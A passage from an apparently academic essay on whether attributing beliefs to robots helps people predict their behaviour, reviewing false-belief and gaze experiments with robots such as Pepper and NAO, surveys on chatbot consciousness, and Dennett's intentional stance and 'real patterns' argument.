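Drayson mainly objects that mental fictionalists have too little reason to doubt that human beliefs exist. She argues that their usual reasons count only against beliefs as Fodor describes them, as computational states inside the head. She adds that even if there were no beliefs, people who talk about them might be mistaken rather than pretending. There is more reason to doubt that robots have beliefs, but her second point still applies, since someone who says that a robot knows where the door is may be sincere but wrong. She also mentions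 the objection that people who talk this way don't feel as if they are playing make-believe. That seems true of a bystander who has a second or two to decide whether a robot will stop.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

Suppose two people at the glass door both predict what the robot will do on the basis that it believes the way is clear. The first thinks the robot really has this belief, and the second only assumes it. Thellman and Ziemke would say that both people have attributed the belief to the robot, and Datteri would say that only the first has. But Datteri could agree with Thellman and Ziemke about everything that each person believes, assumes and predicts. To that extent, they disagree only about how to use the word "attribute".

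The independence claim still holds when it is reworded. One can ask whether people who believe that a robot has a certain mental state predict its behaviour better than people who merely assume that it does. In the formula from the previous section, M would then stand for the mental states a person reasons from. Datteri's definition leaves this question open.

The disagreement is partly factual, though. Datteri describes acceptance as a more or less conscious decision, but a hurried bystander may not decide anything. She may briefly believe, without noticing, that the robot thinks the way is clear. If most people predict robots this way, far fewer people may assume a robot has a mind without believing it than Thellman and Ziemke suppose.

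People who believe that a robot has mental states may also draw conclusions that people who merely assume it do not. For example, someone who believes that the robot thinks the way is clear may expect it to remember the crash and slow down next time, whereas someone who merely assumes this can forget the assumption after the crash. Datteri also expects belief to affect how human a robot seems. He thinks that people will find a robot's mind less human-like if they hold that other people really have beliefs but that the robot has only electrical states which one may call beliefs. This would be so under any definition of attribution.

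### What people say and what they believe

*How people anthropomorphize robots* (Fussell, Kiesler and colleagues, 2008) compared how people described a particular robot with what they thought about robots in general. Participants saw a photograph and read transcripts of a health interview conducted by either a robot or a human, who was polite in half the cases and impolite in the other half. They summarised the interview in their own words and marked adjectives about the interviewer as true or false. Later, they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. The summaries and true-or-false answers contained a good deal of human-like description, but the survey answers contained very little.

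The obvious reading is that people describe a robot in mental terms without believing what they say. Thellman and Ziemke can accept this as attribution without belief, and Datteri as speech without attribution. But the tasks also differed in other ways. One concerned a particular interviewer, while the survey concerned robots in the abstract and asked about moods and feelings, which people may deny to a robot while still thinking that it knows things. Someone may also call an interviewer impolite because of its words, without thinking it meant to offend.

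In Datteri's hallucination example, the man's belief is the response he can't help, and what he accepts is his considered judgement. The participants may likewise have believed, while they were reading, that the robot had attitudes, and their denial in the survey may have been what they accepted on reflection. Datteri allows that someone can say a robot has no mind without being aware of believing that it has one. If the participants were like this, asking people directly whether robots have minds may not reveal what they believe or, on his definition, what they attribute.

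Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014), in *You, Robot*, offer an explanation that would fit either reading. They argue that people attribute mental states to robots, as to anything else, through two kinds of mental process. According to Sytsma's (2013) summary of their view in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, the faster process disposes people to ascribe a wide range of mental states to anything they automatically class as an agent. Slower reflection might then overrule that disposition. A person could start to describe the robot interviewer as she would a human one, then reject the idea of robot feelings when she stops to think.

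Their respondents preferred saying that a robot "identified" the location of a box to saying that it "knew" the location, which suggests that the choice of words on offer also affects people's answers. Someone who can choose only whether the robot "knew" may say yes because this is the nearest way to say that it found the box, but choose a less mental word when one is available. One would expect Datteri's reductionist to answer this way. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because "identified" also has some mental meaning, and a preference for one word does not show that people think the other is false.

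In a 2026 pilot survey, Thellman, Datteri and colleagues tried to distinguish beliefs from acceptances by seeing whether people changed their answers. They suggest that people revise what they accept to stay consistent, but that beliefs are harder to change. They asked 66 participants whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions. Thirty-four said no, 12 said yes and 20 did not know. Participants then rated 15 claims about thinking, such as that it requires a nervous system or that bacteria can do it, and answered the question again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer.

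The researchers take this as a tentative sign that the answers expressed beliefs. The evidence is weak because participants had read a list of claims without any argument or new evidence, so even someone who had accepted a position without believing it had little reason to give it up. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was short and generic. They also did not ask whether anyone used mental states to predict a robot's behavior, so the survey could not identify people who assume a mind without believing in it.

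### Ironic and unironic attribution

Researchers have more recent data on chatbots, which people also describe in mental terms. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an attribution ironic if the speaker doesn't mean it literally, as when a reader says that a character in a novel is jealous. It is unironic if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection, as when someone says that her dog is anxious about a thunderstorm. Shevlin's clearest unironic case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and tried to get it a lawyer, which are risks few people would take for a pretence. Shevlin thinks many users of companion chatbots are somewhere in between or don't know whether they mean it.

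Shevlin reports two surveys that asked people directly. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) explained to participants what consciousness is and asked how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero, and Colombatto and Fleming concluded that most people are willing to attribute some form of experience to such systems. But those two-thirds would include anyone who answered 1%, and someone who gives that answer doesn't believe that ChatGPT is conscious.

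For its Global Dialogues survey, published in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 3,000 people across 70 countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was "sentient or conscious". This is closer to a measure of belief, although "at some point" would include a belief held for only a minute. Chatbots that gradually changed their tone or asked unprompted questions seemed to sway respondents more than expressions of sympathy did. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than others, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

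Both surveys were about consciousness, so they don't show how many users think a chatbot has beliefs and intentions, the states people would use to predict it. They do suggest that we can't assume everyone who talks about a machine's mind is speaking ironically.

Shevlin also doubts that people can keep up an ironic attitude to chatbots for long. Companies often design companion chatbots to weaken that attitude, with first-person speech, emotional language and routines for building a relationship, so a user who wants to stay detached has to keep suppressing ordinary social reactions. The effect of robots may be similar. In the study by Fussell and colleagues, participants who had read the robot's interview tended to describe robots in general as more human-like in a later survey than those who had read the human's. People who at first only assume that a machine has a mind may therefore come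 to believe it, though a silent delivery robot passing by probably gives a bystander much less reason to.

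## What experiments show about predicting robots

To test whether attributing a mind to a robot helps people predict it, a researcher has to record what they expect the robot to do before it acts, then check whether they were right. The researcher also has to show that the predictions were based on a particular mental state people attributed to the robot, which is harder. Surveys of what people believe about machine minds can't show whether attributing a mind helps, because they don't record predictions.

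### Why the belief has to be false

Psychologists who study children faced the same difficulty. Their usual solution is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. Green, Shaw and Kessler, in *Dissociating Visual Perspective Taking and Belief Reasoning*, describe a well-known version in which Anne swaps the contents of a box while Sally is away. An experimenter then asks a child what Sally thinks is in the box. The child knows about the swap, so he will answer incorrectly unless he sets that knowledge aside and works out what Sally believes.

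If Sally had watched the swap, her belief would be true, and the task would have the same weakness as the open doorways, because a child could answer correctly just by looking in the box. Green and colleagues complain that the emphasis on false beliefs neglects true ones, which people represent faster and more accurately. That may be a fair complaint about the psychology of mindreading, but a true-belief task can't show whether a prediction came from the agent's belief or from the facts. With a robot, even a false-belief task doesn't identify someone who, like the engineer at the glass door, thinks only about the sensor.

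Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson which found that children's performance in false-belief tasks hardly depends on whether the character is a doll, a drawing, a person on video or a person in the room. Children predict a doll, which has no beliefs, about as well as they predict a person. This result bears more directly on whether the mind has to be real than the meta-analysis's finding about question wording does.

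This is probably the closest existing research comes to varying whether a mind is real while keeping behaviour the same, since the doll in the experimenter's story acts just as a person with that belief would. The result fits the independence claim well, but it doesn't show whether *believing* in the mind matters, because a child absorbed in a story about a doll may have no view about whether the doll's beliefs are real.

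### A robot behind a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke adapted the false-belief task for robots in what they describe as the first systematic study of how well people infer what a robot knows from what it perceives. Across four experiments, 155 people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the videos, Pepper faces two baskets, one with a ball in it. Someone draws a curtain in front of the robot, silently moves the ball to the other basket, and asks where the ball is. Pepper answers by pointing with one arm.

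The researchers used an eye-tracker to record which arm a viewer looked at before the robot pointed, rather than asking viewers what they expected. A viewer who thinks Pepper saw the move should look at the arm nearer the new basket, and one who thinks Pepper missed it should look at the other arm. In a practice video without this complication, 22 of 60 viewers looked at one of the arms in time, and 20 of those 22 chose the arm on the ball's side. So where people looked seems to reflect what they expected Pepper to do.

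In the first experiment, 30 people saw a blackout curtain and another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. Of the 13 people in the blackout group who gave a usable look, 11 (85%) expected Pepper to point to the old basket, as if it had not seen the move. In the transparent group, 4 of the 10 with usable looks did. Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that people assume a robot can't see through cloth but are unsure whether it can see through clear material. The results support the first claim reasonably well, but ten looks are too few to support the second, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

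The filmed robot had no working vision, so none of these expectations was right or wrong in itself. Thellman and Ziemke instead asked how many of the looks would have been correct if Pepper had had different kinds of sight. If it saw as people do, 17 of the 23 looks (74%) would have been correct. If it could see through cloth but not through a clear curtain, only 6 (26%) would have been. As with the delivery robot's new sensor, the score changes only because the robot would have behaved differently.

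Thellman and Ziemke conclude that robots with non-human senses are harder to predict, at least when people first meet them. That seems right, but the size of the effect depends a lot on their choice of abilities, because few things a robot could do would surprise a viewer more than seeing through blackout cloth.

Their next experiment, on hearing, is hard to interpret. Thirty people watched a version with the blackout curtain and containers that made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain who had learned the noises would know the ball had moved. Eight viewers gave a usable look, and all eight looked at the arm on the side of the ball's original container. Thellman and Ziemke had specified beforehand that this look would mean the viewer expected Pepper not to have heard the move. But they report the result as showing that viewers thought Pepper could hear it, and later cite it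 as evidence that people strongly assume robots are like themselves.

Either the paper has "left" printed in place of "right", or its conclusion is the opposite of the one its data support. If the printed figures are correct, people may have thought that Pepper was deaf, or that it could hear the noises but not interpret them. Until this is resolved, the experiment can't support a claim about how much like humans people assume robots to be.

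### Learning from the robot's behaviour

Thellman and Ziemke then showed the two curtain groups more trials. Pepper always pointed to the ball's real location when it was behind the blackout curtain, as if it could see through cloth, and always to the wrong basket when it was behind the transparent one. The ball moved from left to right on the first trial and alternated direction after that.

| Trial | Usable looks | Correct |
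|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

Most of the improvement came after people had seen Pepper, the robot, point once. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unusual senses by watching it. People certainly got better at predicting Pepper, but it is much less clear that they did so by revising what they thought it could see.

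In the blackout group, Pepper could see through the curtain, so its belief about where the ball was was always true. From the second trial on, a viewer could score perfectly by looking at the arm nearer the ball, without considering what Pepper believed. This half of the experiment is therefore a true-belief task, with the weakness that false-belief tasks are meant to avoid. The transparent group did face a false belief, but viewers could have done just as well with the rule "it points to the empty basket." Because the ball changed sides every time, Pepper alternated arms in both groups, and a viewer who noticed this could have predicted every later trial without watching the ball.

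A better test would change the situation after people had learned, for example by removing the transparent curtain. Viewers who had concluded that Pepper can't see through the curtain should then expect it to point correctly, while viewers who had only learned that it points to the empty basket should expect it to keep doing so. The published figures also combine the two groups, so they don't show whether people improved as much when the belief was false as when it was true.

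### Telling people what the robot can see

In the last of the four experiments, Thellman and Ziemke tried explaining the robot's abilities in advance. Sixty-five new participants watched a blackout trial, a transparent trial and a noisy trial. Before each one, 32 of them read a sentence or two about the robot's senses, for example that it could see through structures that people can't. The other 33 read nothing. Those who read the information predicted correctly in 24 of 38 usable looks (63%), and the others in 16 of 36 (44%).

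This difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that such information may be of limited use. They suggest that people's assumptions may have been too strong for a sentence to change. But the experiment was too small to show that the information is of limited use. A rough calculation from their figures puts its effect between a loss of 4 percentage points and a gain of 41. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size they observed, they would have needed about 105 looks in each group, nearly three times as many as they had.

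On the blackout trial alone, the information raised accuracy by a significant 42 percentage points. One significant result out of three isn't strong evidence either, but the order of the trials could plausibly explain why the information might have helped only there. The blackout trial came first. Participants then read that the next robot could not see through things that are transparent to people. So within a few minutes, they had to believe that one Pepper could see through cloth and that another, apparently identical, could not see through a shower curtain. Some may have stopped taking the information seriously.

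All four experiments lost most of their data because, on average, only 38% of viewers looked at either arm in time. The rest may have had no expectation, or may have had one without moving their eyes. Most participants were in their twenties, and all of them saw the same model of robot on a screen. Thellman and Ziemke think the findings will largely carry over to other robots and to real encounters, though they admit they don't know.

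### Quicker answers about humans

Other researchers have measured how fast people interpret a robot, which is easier to measure than whether they predict it correctly. Tidoni, Holle and colleagues (2022), in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, ran six experiments in which an agent appeared behind a table and then turned to look at something. The agent was one of two human actors, one of two humanoid robots (NAO and Baxter), or a lectern edited to look like an eyeless triangular object. Participants only had to say where the agent was looking in some experiments, but had to say what it was looking at or going to do in others.

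The fourth experiment comes closest to the bystander's problem. Participants learned that an agent looking at a graspable object would grasp it, one looking at a speech bubble would speak, and one looking up or down would do nothing. The 73 people in the analysis took an average of 627 milliseconds to recognise that a human was going to grasp the object, 650 for a robot and 661 for the triangle. When the agent was going to speak, they were faster with humans than with the triangle, but not reliably faster with humans than with robots.

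They gave the wrong answer only about 3% of the time, and their accuracy did not differ reliably between human and robot gaze. Human gaze made them 23 milliseconds faster. That difference would hardly matter to a bystander who has a second or two to predict whether the delivery robot will stop, but a mistake about whether the robot can detect glass would.

The design gives another reason to doubt that this was prediction in the bystander's sense. The instructions specified what each look meant, and the objects stayed on the same sides throughout, so a participant could have pressed the "grasp" key whenever the agent turned left. Tidoni and colleagues recognise this possibility, but reply that if people had followed such a rule, the results would have resembled those of the experiments that asked only about direction, and they did not. This argument is reasonable, but their sixth experiment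 casts doubt on it.

In that experiment, an agent who looked up at a microphone was about to speak. The 45 participants in the analysis recognised this fastest for the triangle (435 milliseconds), then humans (457), then robots (481). Tidoni and colleagues suggest that participants just followed the triangle's movement, and don't think anyone attributed an intention to speak to it. If so, people answered fastest when they weren't attributing a mind to the agent, so speed is a poor guide to whether attributing a mind helps.

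Tidoni and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied true beliefs. They argue that false-belief tasks may measure how well people handle two conflicting pictures of a situation rather than how well they reason about minds. That conflict could well explain why such tasks are hard. But a bystander who sees a glass door that the robot has missed has to handle the same kind of conflict, and an experiment without one can't show how well she would predict the robot's behavior.

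### Seeing through a trick

Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, did record predictions when they studied second-order attribution, which means attributing to a robot a belief about somebody else's mind. In an online study, also of 155 people, participants watched a humanoid robot keep track of a ball under one of two cups. A person then deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball twice. Nineteen per cent of participants predicted that the robot would still find the ball.

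Thellman and colleagues treat this prediction as an implicit sign that those participants thought the robot understood what the person was up to. But someone might equally expect the robot to find the ball because it has a sensor that nobody can distract. The result also can't show whether attribution helps people predict robots, because the researchers infer the attribution from the prediction itself.

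Participants then played a game with a virtual version of the robot. Their earlier predictions about whether it would find the ball affected how they played, but not how they rated its reasoning when the researchers asked them directly. Seeing the robot find the ball changed their ratings but not their play. If this holds up, a questionnaire about what a robot understands may be a bad way to find out which mental states people assume it has when they interact with it.

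### Changing the belief in a mind

None of these studies tried to change whether people believed the robot had a mind. Researchers have come closer in experiments on how a face's gaze draws attention (gaze cueing), such as the 2012 study by Wiese and colleagues. Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues (2014), in *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information*, also recorded brain activity. In their second experiment, every participant saw the same robot face, and the researchers varied only whether they described its eye movements as controlled by a human or programmed in advance.

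Participants had to say whether a letter at the side of the screen was an F or a T. An early brain response, peaking about 120 milliseconds after the letter appeared, was stronger for letters on the side where the robot had looked, but only when participants believed a human controlled the robot. The pictures were identical, so the robot's appearance can't explain the difference.

Both studies changed participants' beliefs about whether a human operator was controlling the robot's gaze. A participant can believe that a person is moving the robot's eyes and still be sure that the robot itself believes nothing. Thellman and Ziemke's claim is about people who disagree over whether the *robot* has mental states, and these experiments didn't create that disagreement.

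They also measured response times and brain activity, not prediction. In the 2014 study, participants knew that the robot's gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear, so following it couldn't have helped them predict anything the robot did.

Wiese, Wykowska and Müller (2014), in *What We Observe Is Biased by What Other People Tell Us*, varied a different belief: how reliable participants thought the gaze was as a guide to the target. In some cases they did this just by telling participants, and the belief also affected how participants' attention followed the gaze. A belief about reliability is a belief about behaviour, and people can hold it about something without a mind, such as a weathervane. A belief in a human operator may work in much the same way, by leading people to expect that the eyes will turn towards something worth seeing. Wykowska and colleagues suggest something similar.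 If so, the belief in a mind matters because it changes what people expect the gaze to do, and Thellman and Ziemke have no reason to deny that.

### Changing the belief about what a robot can see

Several experiments have changed people's beliefs about what a robot can see. These beliefs are narrower than the belief that a robot has a mind, and they matter more for predicting whether it will collide with a glass door.

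In *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) seated people in front of a real NAO robot with a screen on either side of it. The robot turned its head towards one screen, and a letter then appeared on one of them. In half of the blocks, a barrier stood between the robot and the screens. The 46 people in the analysis responded faster to letters on the screen the robot had turned towards, but the advantage was smaller when the barrier blocked its view. The evidence for this reduction is modest (p = .045 in the more conventional of their two analyses), and the measure was response time. The barrier changed what participants saw as well as what they believed, so it isolates the effect of belief less well than an instruction would.

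Other researchers use a task in which a figure stands in a room facing one wall, with dots on that wall and sometimes on the wall behind the figure. Participants say whether a given number matches the number of dots they can see, or the number the figure can see. *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (Blech, Lembcke and colleagues, 2025) compared a man with a box-shaped robot on wheels. In the first experiment, the 120 participants made mistakes on 7.8% of trials when the two views differed and on 2.9% when they matched. Their own view interfered with their answers for both the man and the robot.

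This is a small version of the second bystander's mistake at the glass door, and it supports Thellman and Ziemke's suspicion that people start from their own view of a scene. The interference also ran the other way, as the figure's view affected participants' answers about what they themselves could see. It was not significantly greater for the man than for the robot. Blech and colleagues think general processes of attention explain this well, without participants having to think about the robot's mind. But they varied only how the figure looked, not what participants believed about it.

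In *Level 1 Visual Perspective Taking*, Blech and Liepelt then varied whether participants believed that the figure could see. It wore no goggles, transparent goggles or opaque goggles, and participants were meant to believe that it could see unless the goggles were opaque. In an online experiment with a robot figure and 86 people, participants' own view interfered with their answers for the robot only when they believed that it could see. Here the researchers measured errors as well as response times, but the errors were about which dots the robot could see. A bystander could get that right and still be wrong about what the robot will do next.

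The evidence is mixed. Wahn and colleagues showed people a humanoid robot that was either switched on or switched off (summarised in Zeppelin University's *New Publication in the International Journal of Social Robotics*, 2023). The robot's viewpoint influenced people in both cases, although a robot that is switched off presumably sees nothing. The researchers think that a human-like appearance is enough to produce the effect. Berio, in *Try to see it my way*, reports four follow-up experiments in which features that were not human-like also produced it, as long as they implied that a human was present. People may automatically register which way a robot faces, and use their beliefs about its eyesight only when they deliberately work out what it sees.

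A good test would be to tell people that a robot with no eyes can see. Fărăgău, Boudhar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can It See or Just Look?*, a coursework project at the Technical University of Berlin, but only three people took part in that condition and the students left it out of the analysis. They compared 18 people who saw a robot with eyes to 18 who saw one without eyes and learned that it couldn't see. Only the robot with eyes slowed people's answers about their own view, and the students conclude that removing the eyes eliminated the effect. But the difference between the two groups was far from significant (p = .974 for the relevant interaction). Even a clear difference could have come from either the missing eyes or what participants learned about the robot.

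Thellman and Ziemke's instructions about Pepper are the only manipulation in these experiments for which researchers scored predictions of a robot's action. The instructions changed what participants believed the robot could see, and participants had to infer from that what it believed about the ball. None of the experiments changed people's belief that a robot has a mind of its own and then checked whether they predicted its actions better or worse.

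### The missing experiment

An experiment that did this would have to vary whether people believe the robot has real mental states independently of which mental states they reason from. It could use videos of the delivery robot approaching doorways, half of them open and half closed by glass. The robot never detects the glass, so it never stops.

Each participant would first read one of two short texts describing the same robot with the same sensors. One text would argue that the robot's internal states are real beliefs, and the other that it has no beliefs and that engineers use the word as shorthand. The experimenter would then tell a third of each group to suppose that the robot can't see glass and believes a glass door is an open doorway, and another third to suppose that it sees whatever people see. The rest would receive no instruction and decide for themselves what the robot sees and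 believes.

Every participant would press a key to predict "stop" or "roll on" before the robot reached each doorway, so the study wouldn't lose people whose eyes didn't move. The doorways would come in random order, and the video would end before the robot arrived, so nobody could learn a rule such as "it never stops". The researchers would also occasionally ask what the robot took the doorway ahead to be, to check whether participants were reasoning from the states they were supposed to use.

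If Thellman and Ziemke are right, the text about real beliefs should make no difference among people who suppose the same thing about the robot. Showing that there is no difference would take many participants. With one prediction from each person, the researchers would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 70% correct. Several predictions from each person would reduce that number, but finding no effect among 40 people would be very weak evidence that there is none.

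The text might instead affect only people who were not told what to suppose. This would suggest that belief works by changing which states people attribute. The independence claim would still stand, but a company that advertised its robot as having a real mind might make the robot harder for people on the street to predict.

Thellman and Ziemke would have a harder time explaining a difference in predictions between believers and deniers who had the same instruction. They could reply that the believers had gone beyond the instruction, for instance by expecting the robot to remember its last crash. The researchers could check for this with their questions during the task. If both groups attributed the same states and still predicted differently, that would count against the claim. One possible explanation would be that people pay closer attention to a machine they think has a mind, as the gaze-cueing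 results hint.

The experiment would also help test Datteri's view that attributing a state means believing in it. The researchers could ask participants at the end whether they thought the robot had beliefs. If many of those who had denied it at the start now said that it did, after ten minutes of predicting the robot from its supposed beliefs, that would suggest that it is hard to reason from a robot's mental states for long without coming to believe in them. If they still denied it but had predicted as well as the believers, that would show that people can use a robot's supposed beliefs for prediction without thinking they are real, though Datteri could still decline to call this attribution.

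Another group could read only how the sensor and the braking program work, with no mention of beliefs. If this group predicted as accurately and quickly as the people who supposed that the robot can't see glass, attributing a mind would be unnecessary for a robot this simple. It would then be worth repeating the comparison with a robot whose program is too complicated to explain in a paragraph, because Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful in such cases.

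The researchers could change what people believe about the robot's mind by giving them a different text to read. To change whether the robot has a mind, they would first need to know what it takes for a machine to have beliefs.

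## Dennett's view that being predictable in this way is having a mind

In 1971, Dennett presented the intentional stance only as a way of predicting machines. He later came to think that a machine has beliefs if people can reliably predict what it does, in many different situations, by supposing that it has them. If he is right, an experimenter could give the delivery robot a mind just by changing what it does.

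### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, a player would trace the energy of each input through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

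From the design stance, the player works through the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. She can do this at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a set of parts that generate and test strategies, for example, or as a mass of transistors and switches.

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, point out that Dennett never makes clear whether the design stance includes assumptions about the designer. Dennett says that designers' intentions often don't matter, since someone can use a mainframe computer as a boat anchor. But he also talks about knowing how the chess computer was designed, which seems to assume something about its programmers. The difference matters for the robot at the glass door, because its makers presumably intended it to stop at doors. An engineer who predicts the crash has to go by what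 the sensor does, not by what the makers intended.

Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals, the rules and the information it had. This is the intentional stance, and it assumes the program is well designed as well as in working order. The player may also have to consider what the computer knows about her, such as that she can't see four moves ahead.

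Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the method into steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For the second step, Dennett suggests attributing to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually begins with true ones. A man may falsely believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. The delivery robot's false belief has a similar explanation, since its sensor detects nothing ahead and the way is usually clear when that happens. The bystander who expected the robot to stop followed Dennett's rule but was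 wrong about what the robot's experience had made available.

The method often doesn't single out one action. Dennett says that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so an opponent can ignore the rest. Chess programs now play much better than people, and a human opponent often can't tell which move is best. Dennett already noted in 1971 that predictions could fail for this reason. The opponent can still predict that the program won't give away its queen for nothing and will probably win.

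### From useful predictions to real beliefs

In the 1971 paper, Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way an "intentional system". He says a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He writes that doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs are "misplaced", because calling it an intentional system doesn't imply that it has any.

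The prediction also doesn't depend on calling the ascribed states beliefs and desires. A player who thinks the computer wants her rook will expect the same move as one who thinks its goal specifications give a high value to capturing rooks. Dennett adds that it is much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can really think. So at this stage he answers the usefulness question for chess computers without addressing the reality question, much as Thellman and Ziemke later do for robots.

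Ten years later he answers both. He argues that any system whose behaviour people can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. On this view, having a particular belief is being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett lists the 1971 paper among his earlier arguments for this position, so he evidently saw less of a change than a reader of the two papers might. He admits, though, that he had sometimes written as if whether something has beliefs depended on the observer.

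An obvious objection is that this view makes everything a believer. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he is lecturing. If it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. He replies that this story adds no predictive power, because people already knew that the lectern would do nothing and picked beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs and desires often gives predictions that nobody could practically get in any other way.

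### The Martian and the stockbroker

This reply seems to make believing depend on observers' abilities, an objection raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. People would then seem to be believers only to observers less skilled at physics.

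Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker phone in an order for shares, and they predict from physics alone how each of his fingers will move on the dial and what sounds he will make. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the market would have carried on the same way. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett thinks, they miss a real pattern in the world.

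He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says, "Oh, hello dear", asks whether the caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by working out every event on the journey, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles away and so avoids a collision. The human knows nothing about the intersection, so her success looks like magic to the Martian.

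The stockbroker example is less decisive than it looks. A Martian that good at physics could also calculate, without error, what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, or if a colleague had placed the order. It would lack only a short description that covers these cases together. Dennett therefore needs a reason to think that such a description captures something in the world and isn't just a convenience for creatures who can't do the physics.

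### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) draws on the mathematics of randomness for a test of whether a pattern is real. According to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a series is random if nothing shorter than the series itself can specify it. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody ever finds that description.

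His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. A computer then adds noise by switching the color of some dots.

Suppose that it takes 60 bits to describe the bars (an invented figure). We can then describe the picture as "these bars, with the following exceptions" and list the dots that are wrong. Each exception takes 10 bits, which is enough to identify one dot in 900. If the noise changes 9 dots, the description takes 60 + 90 = 150 bits, a sixth of the full list. If it changes 90 dots, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so the description is no shorter than the full list.

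But a plain list of exceptions is wasteful. If noise changes each dot independently with probability *p*, information theory gives the smallest average number of bits per dot needed to record the changes:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When *p* is 0.25, H(p) is about 0.81, so recording the changes to 900 dots takes about 730 bits. The table shows the same calculation for each noise level in Dennett's pictures, with the 60 bits for the bars added.

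| Share of dots changed | Full list of dots | Bars plus a plain list of exceptions | Bars plus the shortest code for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 bits | 150 bits | 133 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 960 bits | 482 bits |
| 25% | 900 bits | 2,310 bits | 790 bits |
| 33% | 900 bits | 3,030 bits | 883 bits |
| 50% | 900 bits | 4,560 bits | 960 bits |

At 25% noise the bars are still a real pattern because a description shorter than 900 bits exists, even though someone who knew only the plain method would not find it. At 50% noise the bars no longer help shorten the description. Dennett made the 50% picture with the same program as the others, but he denies that it still contains an "indiscernible" pattern.

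The amount of pattern can therefore vary by degrees. The website Geometry Matters shows this with a test by Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six checkerboard images, each noisier than the last. Each took up 65 kilobytes before compression. Afterwards they took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, so the noisiest didn't shrink.

The same test applies to behaviour. A record of whether the delivery robot stopped at each of 1,000 doorways would take 1,000 bits. Someone who knew what was in each doorway could replace the record with the statement that the robot stops when it believes something is in the way and that it can't see glass. If the robot didn't behave as the statement predicts at ten doorways, listing those exceptions would take another 100 bits. The pattern is real if the statement and the list together take fewer than 1,000 bits.

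But an engineer could replace the record just as briefly by saying that the robot brakes when its sensor gets a reading and that glass gives none. The test shows that the robot's behavior has a pattern, but not that it is a pattern of beliefs. To show that, Dennett needs a case where the description in terms of beliefs and goals is much shorter than the alternatives.

He finds one in the Game of Life, a simulation invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. Nothing is hidden, so anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly.

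In principle, one could arrange the cells to form a computer that can run any program, including one for chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. To predict its next chess move from the rule, an observer would have to work out the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knew which cells stood for which moves could instead work out the best move and predict that the machine would make it. She might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine. But this would take far less work than applying the rule, and less than taking the design stance, which would still require her to follow the program.

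### What follows for robots

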